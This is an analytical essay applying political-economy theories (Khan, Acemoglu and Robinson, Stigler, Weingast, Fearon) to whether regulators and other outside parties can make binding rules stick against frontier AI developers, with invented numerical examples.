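# Whether externally imposed constraints on AI developers can hold when they do not reflect the balance of power

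## Formal authority, actual power and what it means for a rule to hold

AI governance is the set of laws, contracts, corporate charters and voluntary promises that direct how companies build and release AI. Much of it comes from outside the companies. A legislature may require tests before a release, a regulator may order a product off the market, a charity's board may hold a veto over a company the charity controls, and a foreign government may stop chips from crossing its border. Political economists have found that in other fields, such rules often weaken when they go against the interests of people strong enough to resist them. It is an open question whether the same will happen with AI companies, because governments hold considerable power over them and a rule can itself change who holds power.

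Suppose a regulator orders a company to switch off an AI service until it passes a safety test. The statute clearly allows the order. But the company can afford the daily fine for three years, and hospitals, banks and two ministries rely on the service and would start complaining within a week of a shutdown. If the company refuses, the regulator must choose between a long fight that it may lose and a compromise that leaves the service running. Nobody can predict the outcome from the statute.

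Formal power, or *de jure* power, is what a law, charter or office assigns. Actual power, or *de facto* power, comes from money, force, organisation, knowledge or being needed by others, and a party can have it without legal title. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a well-known model of how the two interact, but *Political Settlements and Development* (Kelsall, Schulz et al., 2022) criticises it for containing hardly any theory of actual power.

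Here, a constraint is a rule that forbids, requires or sets conditions on something an AI developer would otherwise decide for itself. An outside designer is anyone who writes a constraint without being bound by it. A constraint holds when it stays in force, the developer complies with it, and the developer behaves differently as a result. The last condition matters because a company can fully comply with a rule that requires only what it was going to do anyway.

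A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It depends on investors, staff, customers and the suppliers of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run the models. Legislatures write statutes for it, regulators and courts apply them, and a board or trust may hold formal rights within the company. Foreign governments control some of its supplies and markets. A developer bound by a rule may also lose customers to rivals that are not. Some of these parties have several interests. A defence ministry, for example, may favour strict rules for developers and also be a large buyer of their models.

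### How a constraint fails

A constraint can fail in five ways, which leave different traces.

| Way of failing | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A legislature, court or board removes the rule | The formal act that ends it, and a record of who pressed for it |
| Dilution before it takes effect | Its designers narrow it, delay it or add exemptions | Successive drafts, compared with what the regulated party asked for |
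| Non-enforcement | The rule stands, the developer breaks it and the enforcer does little | Known breaches without penalties, or penalties smaller than the gain from the breach |
| Evasion | The developer keeps to the wording and carries on in another form or place | Activity that moves just outside the rule's definitions or borders once it takes effect |
| Capture | The institution survives but decides as the party it regulates would wish | Decisions that follow the company's preferences over many cases, against the institution's mandate |

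Repeal is easy to see, but recognising the other ways a rule can fail to hold takes judgement. Legislators sometimes narrow a bill because the first draft was bad, so a weaker text is evidence of the regulated party's power only if the changes match what that party requested and reduce its obligations. A regulator that repeatedly sides with a company may be under its influence, or the company may have been right. Cases in which the regulator overruled its own technical staff would help to distinguish between these explanations.

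An absence of penalties is even harder to interpret, because it is consistent with both full compliance and no enforcement at all. The bus queue described by the economist Mushtaq Khan (2010) in *Political Settlements and the Governance of Growth-Enhancing Institutions* is a useful comparison. People queue partly out of habit, and while they do, nobody needs to police the stop. But they are more likely to form the habit where someone would punish pushing and the next bus is coming soon. Without those conditions, Khan argues, queuing would give way rather quickly to displays of strength. Similarly, if a safety regulator has recorded no penalties, developers could be complying out of a habit that real enforcement supports, or out of one that has persisted after that support disappeared. Finding out which requires looking for breaches through audits or staff testimony, without relying on the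 regulator's records.

Khan also suggests that not every violation should count as a failure, because a powerful group may accept the rest of a rule only if some violations are tolerated. In his view, a rule that is weaker on paper but closer to the existing distribution of power can do more good than an ambitious one that provokes conflict.

### Khan's account of holding power

Khan wanted to explain why the same institution, such as industrial policy, produced excellent results in some developing countries and very poor ones in others. He starts by observing that a rule can raise the total benefit to society and always affects who gets it. His example is a lake that people overuse because access is free. Giving either one person or a group the right to decide how much anyone may take could save the lake. But who gained would depend on who held the right, and everyone else would lose access,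 which gives them a reason to fight the rule even if it is good for the lake.

How well they can fight depends on what Khan calls holding power, the capability to engage in conflicts and survive them. He takes the idea from the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. The regulator's order creates the same situation. Either the company complies or the regulator backs off, and each outcome is stable, because once one side has yielded, the other has no reason to change course and the side that yielded would only start a ruinous fight by resisting again. The structure of the game does not determine which outcome occurs. Khan argues that the side better able to hold out is more likely to get its way, and that this ability depends on both the losses it can inflict on others and the losses it can absorb.

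Money helps with both, but Khan also lists the ability to organise, the number of people a group can mobilise, and whether others see its cause as legitimate. He adds that the rich may be worse at absorbing pain because they have commitments to meet. By the same reasoning, a company that has promised its investors steep growth might be unable to endure a suspension that a smaller firm with fewer debts would survive.

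If a rule distributes benefits roughly in line with holding power, no strong group has much reason to contest it, and it is easy to enforce. If it does not, groups that get less than they believe they could win will try to change the rule legally, break it and accept the consequences, or fight openly, which makes the rule hard to enforce. The enforcer may then settle for partial enforcement, or may press on and bear what Khan calls transition costs, which range from strikes and demonstrations to violence. The contest lasts until the rule changes enough to satisfy the powerful groups, or the distribution of power changes and they give up. Khan calls a combination of institutions and power a political settlement when the two fit together and can keep the economy and the political order going.

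An economist might propose compensating those who lose from a rule out of the total gain it creates. Khan thinks the gain is often large enough for this, but that the approach is politically unsound. The transfers themselves have costs, a promise to keep paying may not be credible, and the claimants may together demand more than the rule creates.

*Beyond Institutions* (Kelsall and vom Hau, 2020) objects that the game of chicken makes politics look like a contest with a single winner, when some problems have solutions that benefit everyone if people can coordinate. The criticism is slightly unfair, because both sides can lose in chicken, but it does show a limit of the model. Each developer might accept some safety rules if it were sure its rivals would follow them too. The obstacle in those cases is a lack of assurance, which the relative strength of regulator and company does little to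 explain.

Khan's analysis has another limit that matters for AI. He recognises that institutions also affect power, since they generate the incomes that help groups hold out in conflicts. But when he analyses a single institution, he takes the distribution of power as given because he thinks one institution is unlikely to shift it. That assumption is reasonable for a village water rule but less safe in an industry with a few leading firms, where one rule about ownership or access to chips may decide which of them grows.

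Khan also built the theory for developing countries, where much power rests on patronage networks outside the formal economy. In advanced countries, he argues, power rests largely on incomes that formal institutions generate, which is why states there can enforce their rules effectively. If he is right, this is somewhat encouraging for regulators in the United States or Europe, because an AI company's wealth consists largely of contracts, shares and property that courts uphold. Anyone who applies Khan's more pessimistic cases to such a company has to show that its power no longer depends on formal institutions, or that it can use them against the enforcer.

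### Whether a settlement needs an agreement

In *Towards a Universal Political Settlement Concept*, Tim Kelsall (2018), a development researcher at the London institute ODI, objects to Khan's use of the word "settlement". He points out that in ordinary speech people settle when they stop fighting and accept something, even if they do not much like it. He calls a balance of forces that merely persists a stalemate. His example is Afghanistan, where almost all the powerful factions were using violence to change the distribution of power and foreign military assistance kept the deadlock going. Kelsall thinks parties to an agreement have a stake in its institutions because they expect conflict if it breaks down, while parties to a stalemate are looking for the earliest chance to change things.

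Khan (2018), in *Power, Pacts and Political Settlements*, replied that an agreement explains little, because someone still has to enforce it. Powerful groups cheat on their bargains as other people do, and no higher authority can hold them to their word. He calls Kelsall's picture a "planned order", in which leaders agree on institutions and then implement them, and contrasts it with an "interactive order" that emerges as many organisations respond to one another. His evidence is from England, where Magna Carta, in 1215, was an explicit agreement between a king and his barons that kings should rule with the consent of those who paid the taxes. It was annulled almost at once, and for centuries English politicians repeatedly revived and shelved it. The Bill of Rights of 1689 restored the principle of a limited monarchy, and this time it lasted. By then the groups who wanted this had grown stronger,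 and William of Orange had invaded with around 15,000 mercenaries, enough to tip the balance of power. The defeated Catholics never agreed to the result, and the winners went on fighting over it among themselves. More than four and a half centuries of other changes separate the two documents, so the comparison illustrates Khan's claim without really testing it.

The two positions are closer than the dispute over the word "agreement" suggests. Kelsall allowed from the start that an agreement could be informal, or imposed on one side. Kelsall and colleagues kept this view in their 2022 book, where they count both tacit understandings and terms that a stronger party imposes by threat. They liken a settlement to a common-law marriage, which a couple renew from day to day without any document. Khan granted in his reply that he would see no significant difference if "agreement" were only shorthand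 for many separate interactions.

Khan's argument about enforcement is stronger than Kelsall's, because a signature on a safety pledge, or a company's public support for a bill, is weak evidence that the rule will hold. But Kelsall's distinction between accepting a rule and waiting it out is still useful. A developer that has accepted a rule and one that is waiting for a weaker government may have the same record of compliance this year, but they will act differently once the balance of power shifts. An observer can look for signs of waiting, such as continued lobbying for repeal or new facilities in places the rule does not reach.

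### Measuring power before the contest

A more serious difficulty for Khan is circularity. If an analyst infers from a rule's failure that power was against it, and from another rule's survival that power favoured it, no event could count against the theory. Khan comes close to inviting this charge when he writes that a group's determination and strategy are hard to observe, and that conflict is often the only way to establish who has holding power. He explains that if people could judge relative power from wealth and numbers, the weaker side would concede beforehand and most conflicts would never begin. This is a good reason to expect that no advance measure of power will predict every outcome, but analysts still need one to avoid circularity.

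Khan himself infers power from history, by looking at how groups have organised and how earlier conflicts ended. This avoids circular reasoning as long as the analyst keeps those earlier conflicts separate from the one being explained. However, researchers have not converged on a method. Behuria, Buur and Gray (2017), in *Studying Political Settlements in Africa*, found that scholars had used the concept of holding power in different ways and studied it by different methods.

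Kelsall and colleagues tried to measure power by having 129 experts score political settlements in 42 countries over periods going back to 1960 or independence. They found a strong relationship between the concentration of power and economic development. The scores make the theory easier to test, but the experts were judging past periods, and most of them will have known how those periods turned out. The finding also concerns economic development rather than the survival of a particular rule.

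Kelsall and vom Hau offer something closer to a checklist that can be used in advance. They look for groups with a capacity for violence, informal influence over who rules, strategically important economic power, the ability to mobilise large numbers of people, or electoral support for views hostile to the system. Their list of ways to disrupt a political order includes crippling disinvestment as well as coups and strikes. They add that a group need never use such power, as long as leaders know it exists. Some of the scoring still depends on the analyst imagining what a group could do.

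An analyst can estimate each side's money, alternatives, capacity to wait and number of allies before a dispute between an outside designer and an AI developer is settled. Money means a side's reserves compared with what it would spend on compliance, fines and litigation. Alternatives are what a side could turn to without the other, such as a replacement for the company's service or another country for the company to operate from. Capacity to wait is how long a side can hold out before an election, a debt payment or public anger forces it to give way. The number of allies should include only those who would act, but it should include weak ones, since Khan insists that hardly any group can overturn an order alone and that minor groups gain power through coalitions.

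In the case of the suspended service, the company has more money and can wait longer. It would lose much of that advantage if a rival could take over the hospitals' contracts within a month, or if its chip supplier were willing to halt deliveries at the government's request. An analyst who records these factors on the day of the order and states which side they favour has made a claim that can turn out false. It would be evidence against the theory if a constraint held for years against parties stronger on all four counts, or if one collapsed although its defenders were stronger on all four. Most real disputes will probably be mixed and so provide weaker evidence.

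## How a regulated party can win back influence that a rule takes away

An estimate of the two sides' strength when a rule takes effect can soon go out of date, because the losing side can respond by becoming stronger. A company that loses a vote in the legislature can hire lobbyists, fund candidates, recruit officials or pay for research that supports its case. Its effort will depend on how much it stands to gain.

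In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) modelled how a group can win back influence that a rule takes away. They wanted to explain why political institutions in many countries changed often while the economic order stayed much the same. For example, Bolivia had 11 constitutions in the nineteenth century, and planters in the American South kept an economy of large estates and cheap labour after the Civil War ended slavery. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) published a more general version of the model under the same title. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) listed that version among their theoretical work on institutions when it awarded them a share of the economics prize.

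### A contest between a small group and a large one

The model has a small elite and a much larger group of citizens, and the two groups want different economic rules. In the original version, the elite are landowners who want to hold wages down. The groups compete for power in every period, and the winner decides that period's economic rules and the next period's political system. Democracy gives the citizens a formal advantage that they lack under dictatorship.

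The elite's power is its members' total spending multiplied by the power each unit of money buys. The citizens' power is their formal advantage, if they have one, plus a random amount that represents how well they organise in each period, since protest movements grow in some years and fade in others. The elite must decide how much to spend before it knows how well the citizens will organise, and it wins if its power at least equals theirs.

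In the case of AI, the elite could be a few frontier developers, the citizens could be the public, and the formal advantage could be the powers that a statute gives a regulator.

Citizens in the 2008 version can also spend money on politics, but they spend nothing if they outnumber the elite by enough. Acemoglu and Robinson take the reason from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to act on a shared interest because each member benefits whether or not they contribute. Suppose a rule costs one company $100 million a year and saves 50 million users $2 each. The totals are equal, but the company has good reason to pay for lawyers, while no user has reason to spend an afternoon defending the rule. Olson thought large groups could overcome this by offering something that only contributors receive, such as a union's insurance.

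Kelsall and colleagues complain that the model has hardly any theory of actual power, which is a fair criticism of how it treats citizens. In the model, citizens' strength depends largely on luck, and one year's luck has no effect on the next year's. Real campaigns sometimes leave behind organisations whose staff, members and expertise make the next campaign easier.

### Why the odds can stay the same

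Each member of the elite keeps spending until one more dollar brings in only a dollar's worth of expected benefit. In symbols, the condition is:

φ × f(margin) × (ΔR + βΔV) = 1

Here φ is the power that a dollar buys. The margin is the elite's total power minus the citizens' formal advantage, which is how strong the random part of the citizens' power must be to defeat the elite. The term f(margin) is the probability density of that random part at the margin, or roughly the chance that one more unit of power would decide the contest. ΔR is what an elite member gains this period if the elite wins. ΔV is how much better off that member would be starting the next period under dictatorship than under democracy, and β is the weight the member gives to the future.

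Suppose a reform gives the citizens a formal advantage of size η but leaves the gains from winning and φ, the power that each unit of money buys, unchanged. The condition can then hold only at the same margin as before, so the elite must buy extra power equal to η. Each of its M members must spend an extra η/(φM). The elite's chance of winning depends only on the margin, so it also returns to its old level. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

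Under invariance, citizens still prevail in years when they organise unusually well, and they do so as often as they would have without the reform. The elite is worse off, however, because it spends more for the same chance of winning. If a company responded to a regulator in this way, the main effect would be more lobbying.

The exact cancellation depends on convenient assumptions. Money must work equally well before and after the reform, the formal advantage must simply add to the citizens' strength, and each extra dollar must be no harder to give up than the last. Acemoglu and Robinson treat invariance as a special case. Their more general result, which is much easier to believe, is a partial offset, in which the reform reduces the elite's chance of winning by less than it would if the elite did not respond.

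### An illustration with one company and a new regulator

The figures in this example are invented. A company gains $100 million in any year when a licensing decision goes in its favor, and $1 million of political spending buys one unit of influence. The company's margin is the influence it has bought minus the regulator's formal advantage.

| Margin | Chance that the company gets its way | Percentage points added by the last 10 units |
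|---|---|---|
| −20 or lower | 0% | 0 |
| −10 | 5% | 5 |
| 0 | 20% | 15 |
| 10 | 46% | 26 |
| 20 | 65% | 19 |
| 30 | 77% | 12 |
| 40 | 85% | 8 |
| 50 | 89% | 4 |

Each percentage point added to the chance of success is worth $1 million to the company, so ten units, which cost $10 million, are worth buying if they add more than 10 points. Before the regulator exists, the company spends $30 million and has a 77% chance of success. It stops there because another $10 million would add only 8 points, worth $8 million.

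The legislature then creates a regulator with a formal advantage of 20 units. If the company kept spending $30 million, its margin would fall to 10 and its chance to 46%. Spending another $10 million would raise that chance by 19 percentage points, and a further $10 million would add 12 more, so the company spends the extra $20 million. This brings its total to $50 million and its chance back to 77%. Its expected profit after political spending falls from $47 million to $27 million.

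So far the company has considered only the current year. If winning would also remove the regulator for the following year, the company would save the $20 million it would otherwise spend on outweighing it. The company values each dollar saved next year at 90 cents, so the value of winning rises to $118 million. The company still stops at a 77% chance of winning, because another 8 percentage points would be worth only $9.4 million, less than they would cost. If the regulator's advantage were 40 units, however, winning would be worth $136 million and those 8 points $10.9 million. The company would buy them and reach 85%, so doubling the regulator's formal advantage would make the company more likely to win.

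Acemoglu and Robinson derive the same paradox in general form. This result is less certain than the rest of their model, because they also find that the effect could go either way once democracy makes the elite's money less effective. The underlying incentive is still plausible. A company fights harder against a rule that would be expensive for years, and a company that expects its market to grow has more future profit to protect.

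### When the offset fails

A large enough formal advantage for the regulator can make it unprofitable for a company to resist. Suppose the company again considers only the current year and the regulator's advantage is 50 units. A 77% chance of winning would now cost $80 million and bring in $77 million on average, and no other outlay would do better, so the company spends nothing and loses. Political spending rises with the regulator's advantage up to about 47 units, then drops to zero. A company that also counted future years would keep resisting at larger advantages.

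In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, democracy can become permanent when citizens have such a strong advantage that the elite no longer finds it worthwhile to fight. But the same advantage can also allow another equilibrium, in which members of the elite keep spending on the fight because they expect one another to.

They disagree with Khan's preference for modest rules because, in their model, modest reforms are the easiest to cancel. The difference arises largely because Khan takes the distribution of power as given. An ambitious rule may be safer than a compromise if a legislature can give the regulator enough authority to end the contest. Otherwise, the ambitious rule leads to a longer and more expensive fight.

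Legislators can also make money less useful. Suppose they give the regulator its advantage of 20 units and also restrict lobbying and the hiring of former officials, so that a unit of influence now costs $1.5 million. The company's best choice is then a margin of 20, which costs it $60 million and gives it a 65% chance of winning. It spent only $50 million before the restrictions and was more likely to win, so higher political spending is poor evidence that a company has gained influence.

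Reducing what the company stands to gain also works. If competition from a rival cut the value of a favourable decision from $100 million to $50 million, the company would stop contesting the regulator with 20 units, even without limits on lobbying. This is why Acemoglu and Robinson recommend political and economic reforms at the same time. Their example is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained authority over the Crown and old trading monopolies lost their privileges. Khan explains the same settlement by saying that its supporters had already grown stronger, which may also be partly right.

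An elite also has less incentive to win back influence when a rule is slow to reverse, because it would have to wait for the full benefit of regaining power. But in the 2006 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson found that slow reversal gives the elite more reason to prevent the reform. By this logic, a statute that would be hard to repeal should face the strongest opposition before it passes.

Finally, the regulated parties may be too numerous to organise. Suppose five equal companies would share the $100 million gain and there is no regulator yet. The first $10 million of political spending would raise their chance of getting the gain from 20% to 46%. That increase is worth $26 million to the industry but only $5.2 million to each company, so none would spend the $10 million. With two companies, the increase would be worth $13 million to each, so one would spend the money or they would split the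 cost. They would then stop, because the next $10 million of spending would be worth only $9.5 million to each.

A group can overcome this problem even if it is not small. Acemoglu and Robinson show that elite members who value the future enough can act together by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who does not contribute. A single member with a large enough stake may also contribute enough for everyone, as Olson expected. There are few frontier AI developers and they deal with one another repeatedly, so a regulator should not count on their failing to organise. They may still want different things, which Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out by giving every member of the elite the same preferences.

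### Captured democracy and captured regulators

In the basic model, winning one contest is enough to overturn the political system. That is unrealistic for a democracy and for most regulators. A company may influence a licensing decision without having nearly enough support to abolish the agency that makes it.

Acemoglu and Robinson therefore add a second threshold: the elite needs more power to end democracy than to choose the economic rules. The result can be what they call a captured democracy, in which elections continue for a long time while economic policy follows the elite's wishes.

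Suppose that, for the company in the example, abolishing the regulator requires 40 more units of influence than winning a decision. With its $50 million, the company has a 77% chance of winning each year's decision but only a 5% chance per year of abolishing the regulator. The regulator would survive for 20 years on average and decide in the company's favour in about 15 of them. An observer who checked only whether the regulator still existed would think the reform had succeeded.

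The model also implies that the elite may get its preferred economic rules more often under democracy than under dictatorship. Under dictatorship, the second threshold protects the elite because the citizens need extra power to change the system, and spending another dollar adds little to that protection. Under democracy, the elite is the side that needs extra power, so another dollar helps it more. The elite therefore spends so much on trying to end democracy that it also wins most of the ordinary decisions. This result assumes that larger shifts in the citizens' strength are steadily less likely than smaller ones. Otherwise, the elite can still win many decisions under democracy, but not necessarily more than under dictatorship.

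Citizens keep the captured system because they get something else from it, which in the 2008 version is a public service that only democracy provides. People might similarly support an AI regulator because it handles their complaints well, even if its decisions about the most powerful models favour the developers.

Acemoglu and Robinson offer Colombia as one historical parallel. In 1958, its Liberal and Conservative parties agreed to split the legislature equally and alternate the presidency for 16 years, which kept out parties that might have represented peasants and workers. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this kind of dominance helped preserve cheap rural labour, but they call the link a conjecture and say their historical cases do not test the model.

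George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, had described a more direct route to capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation, and that governments design and operate it mainly for the industries' benefit. The state can provide subsidies, fixed prices, barriers against new competitors and other advantages that an industry cannot easily get for itself. Politicians need votes and money, which an organised industry can supply, while an ordinary voter has little reason to study a licensing rule. Like Olson, Stigler expected a small group with much at stake to beat a large group whose members each have little to lose.

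The two accounts require different evidence. If Stigler is right, capture may begin with the statute, so the evidence would be who asked for it and whom it keeps out of the market. A leading AI developer that supports expensive licences may want protection from smaller rivals. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite works to neutralise a rule that starts out against its interests, so the evidence would be a change in the regulator's decisions over time.

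Regulated industries do not always win. In 1978, Congress voted to phase out federal control of air fares and routes, although most large American airlines wanted to keep it. They failed to prevent the change even though they were few, well organised and had a great deal to lose.

### The puzzle of low political spending

The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1972 that companies seem to buy much less political influence than they would if it were such a good investment. Campaign spending in the United States was then about $200 million, while government decisions affected hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) returned to the question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, using data from the 2000 elections, long before AI companies had political committees.

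"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" reports that candidates, parties and political committees had raised about $3 billion, and estimates that individuals gave $2.4 billion of it, at an average of $115. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in a year when the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. Dairy producers gave $1.3 million, and a law passed two years later gave them price supports worth almost $1 billion.

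Legal limits do not explain these small sums. Only 4% of contributions to congressional candidates from political action committees, the legal vehicles for such donations, were at or near the $10,000 maximum. About 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no such committee. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most donors give for much the same reasons people take part in politics in other ways, and that contributions are mainly a form of consumption.

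Some of these comparisons exaggerate the puzzle. The government would have bought most of its weapons whatever the contractors gave, so $134 billion is far more than they could have lost by giving nothing. Sugar is a better case, because the subsidy depended on a vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that, without the industry's contributions, the House of Representatives would have rejected the subsidy in 1985 by 210 votes to 203. The House actually passed it by 267 to 146. The industry had given $192,000 and gained more than $5 billion over five years.

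Those figures are hard to reconcile with the model. The subsidy was worth $1.1 billion a year, so an extra $1 million from sugar producers would have paid for itself if it had raised the subsidy's chance of surviving a single year by a tenth of a percentage point. Either more money would have achieved almost nothing, or the producers could not agree on who should pay. The original estimate may also be wrong, because the industry would naturally give to legislators from sugar-growing districts, who would probably support the subsidy without any donations. Ansolabehere and colleagues found little relationship between contributions and votes after accounting for differences between legislators and between their constituents. They also report that only about one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy votes.

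This is strong evidence against the idea that companies simply buy votes with campaign contributions, but weaker evidence against the idea that they can offset formal rules, because contributions are only one source of actual power and possibly a minor one. Defenders of the second idea can point to three cheaper sources.

One way a regulated party can regain influence is through access to legislators. A donation may secure a meeting at which a lobbyist proposes changing a definition in a draft bill. Legislators might not have to abandon any public position to grant such a request, so a small donation could be enough. If the change is made before the final vote, a study of votes will not detect it.

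A developer that would find a campaign expensive may still be able to influence a regulator through information, at almost no extra cost. It already tests its models for its own purposes, and a regulator with few engineers may rely on the results. The developer can influence the regulator's view of what is feasible by choosing which results to emphasise.

A company may also have structural power, meaning that others depend on its investment or services, as hospitals might depend on an AI service. Officials will take this dependence into account even if the company makes no threats and employs no lobbyists.

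All three replies are reasonable, but they preserve less of Acemoglu and Robinson's mechanism than their defenders may want. In that mechanism, a reform leaves the elite's chance of winning unchanged only because the elite acquires more power when the old amount is no longer enough. Strengthening a regulator does not make hospitals more dependent on a company's AI service. If the company's influence comes mainly from a fixed source such as that dependence, the reform will reduce its chance of winning, even if it is very strong both before and after. Easily acquired influence restores that chance only if the company can expand it in response, for instance by producing more technical evidence or signing up more hospitals.

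Researchers could test the theory that regulated companies win back influence by following a company from before a rule takes effect until several years afterwards. They would record its lobbying, its hiring of officials, its technical submissions and the number of public bodies that rely on it, and compare these with the regulator's decisions. If these measures rose and decisions then moved in the company's favour, that would support the theory. If the company's efforts did not increase and the regulator kept ruling against it, the formal advantage the rule gave the regulator would have lasted.

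## Rules that last because several parties defend them

A regulator that confronts an AI developer alone may lose despite strong formal powers. But the developer also depends on suppliers and customers, and a rule can bind it if enough of them would act together against a breach, even if each is weaker than the developer. The rule is then self-enforcing, meaning that each party that could break it prefers to keep it, given what the others would do.

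The idea comes from research on why rulers who command armies respect their citizens' rights. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that limits on a government last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them, which they will if they expect citizens to resist a violation together. Such resistance is hard to organise because a violation seldom hurts all citizens equally.

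### A ruler and two groups

Weingast's game has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler can respect both groups, take wealth from both, or take it from one and give the other a share. The groups then decide, at the same time, whether to resist. Resistance is costly and succeeds only if both groups join in. The table shows the payoffs used in an experiment with this game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), as gains and losses compared with the payoffs when the ruler respects both groups.

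| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler takes from both, and neither resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| The ruler takes from both, and both resist | Loss | −1 | −1 |
| The ruler takes from A and pays B, and neither resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| The ruler takes from A and pays B, and only A resists | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| The ruler takes from A and pays B, and only B resists | +2 | −6 | 0 |
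| The ruler takes from A and pays B, and both resist | Loss | −1 | −1 |

When the ruler takes from a group, the group loses 6 but the ruler gains only 3, because the seizure destroys the rest. Taking from both groups is risky for the ruler, since each group loses 6 if both give in and only 1 if both resist. Taking from group A alone and paying group B is safer. If A resists, B gains 1 by staying out and loses 1 by helping, so B stays out. A expects this and gives in, since resisting alone would only add to its losses.

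The groups can do better if they will face the same ruler again. Suppose each group resists any seizure, including one that benefits it, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever fails to resist, their cooperation ends and the ruler takes from both from then on. By helping A, B gives up 2 this year, which is the difference between gaining 1 and losing 1. It also avoids losing 6 in every later year. Let δ be the value that B places today on one unit of wealth next year. B will help if:

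6δ / (1 − δ) > 2

This is true whenever δ is above 1/4, so even a fairly impatient group would help. The ruler then expects joint resistance and takes nothing, so the groups never have to resist.

The game does not guarantee this outcome, because the groups might just as easily expect no help from each other. They also need to agree on what counts as a seizure. If A regards a new tax as theft and B thinks it is normal, B will not act and A will conclude that B has deserted it. A clear public rule gives both groups the same test. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) calls such rules focal points and argues that a lasting constitution must also lower the stakes of politics, for powerful elites as well as ordinary citizens.

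Weingast applied his game to England's Glorious Revolution. The Tories had supported the Crown against their Whig opponents, but James II alienated them too, and in 1688 leading members of both parties combined against him. The Bill of Rights then listed things a monarch could not do, which gave the parties a common standard for later disputes. This is compatible with Khan's emphasis on the winners' strength, because parties that agree on when to resist still need enough strength to succeed.

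This is encouraging for outsiders who design rules, because writing a clear rule takes less power than enforcing it. A legislature, or an occupying army that writes a constitution and then leaves, may succeed if local parties have their own reasons to defend what it wrote.

### How people play the game

Cason and Mui recruited 378 people, mainly students at two universities, to play repeated versions of the game for money. Repeating the game reduced abuse by leaders. But when the players could not communicate, leaders still exploited one player and paid off the other at least half the time.

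One reason is that leaders also respond to earlier rounds. Abuse became routine in some of the games that lasted eight rounds, and in nine of these only the favoured player resisted in the first round. The leader made that player the next victim in eight of the nine. When the experimenters shuffled the players' labels each round, so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, favoured players resisted significantly more often.

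Private messages about what each player intended to do also reduced abuse substantially. In an earlier experiment with one-off encounters, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) found that messages raised the share of cases without abuse from 7% to between 25% and 37%. Leaders who could read the messages used them to choose their victims. Joint resistance succeeded 58% of the time when players could converse freely, compared with 15% when communication was more restricted, according to *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015).

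*Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rates of abuse and resistance when every player was a group, so it may matter little that companies decide as groups while the students decided individually. A larger difference is that the students knew all the payoffs, while a cloud provider thinking of dropping its biggest customer has to guess them. The direction of these effects is therefore more likely to carry over to AI than the percentages. A regulator can keep secret who reported a breach, whereas a developer will know which provider cancelled its contract.

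### Signals that everyone can see

Weingast assumed that both groups see exactly what the ruler does. The political scientist James Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, dropped that assumption and modelled a large population that can remove a ruler only if enough people protest. Even when everyone sees everything, there is an equilibrium in which nobody protests because nobody expects others to. If people see only how the ruler treats them personally and small protests go unnoticed, every equilibrium leaves the citizens with nothing.

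Fearon argues that regular elections solve this problem. If a ruler cancels an election whose date everyone knew, all citizens learn of it at once and know that the others have too. Election results also combine what millions of people have separately observed about the government's performance.

A safety rule could work in a similar way if it required a developer to publish an independent auditor's verdict by 1 March each year. On 2 March, every customer and supplier would know whether the verdict had appeared. The verdict would also draw on evidence that no single customer has. A developer that chose its own auditor could undermine the rule while still meeting the deadline, much as a government can rig a vote that it holds on time.

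### Why a losing party might comply

A developer may accept decisions that go against it if it expects to gain more by staying within the system than by fighting it. The political scientist Adam Przeworski made a similar argument about democracy in 1991. Parties that lose an election may step down because they could win a later one, while a fight for power would do them harm and might fail.

Fearon puts the condition into symbols. Let p be a party's chance of winning an election, q its chance of seizing power by force, and α the share of the value of government that a fight would destroy. The party prefers elections if p is at least (1 − α)q. Its opponent must prefer them too, which sets an upper limit, so both comply if:

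(1 − α)q ≤ p ≤ (1 − α)q + α

Suppose a party would win a fight 80% of the time and the fight would destroy a quarter of what it is fighting for. It will accept elections if it can win at least 60% of them. If the fight would destroy half, it will accept elections as long as it can win at least 40%.

A developer could make a similar calculation. If it could defeat a regulator 80% of the time by litigating, lobbying and threatening to leave the country, but would lose a quarter of its business in the process, it should accept a regulator that rules in its favour 60% of the time. Khan expects a rule to hold when it roughly matches the balance of power. Under Przeworski's condition, the more a fight would destroy, the further a rule can depart from what the stronger side could win.

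Fearon objects that a weighted coin toss would meet the condition as well as an election, or better, because its odds could be set to match each side's strength. His objection is a serious problem for a theory of why countries hold elections, but it doesn't undermine the explanation of why losers comply.

### Enforcement among equals

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Mushtaq Khan on using institutional economics to predict effective government reforms*, Khan argues that people follow rules when equally powerful people check them, which he calls horizontal enforcement. Police and regulators enforce vertically, from above, and he thinks they can succeed only if at least 90% of enforcement is already happening among equals. He wants them to keep enforcing rules, but not to expect pressure from above to be enough. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) likewise criticises social scientists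 for equating law with a stable government that can enforce its rules.

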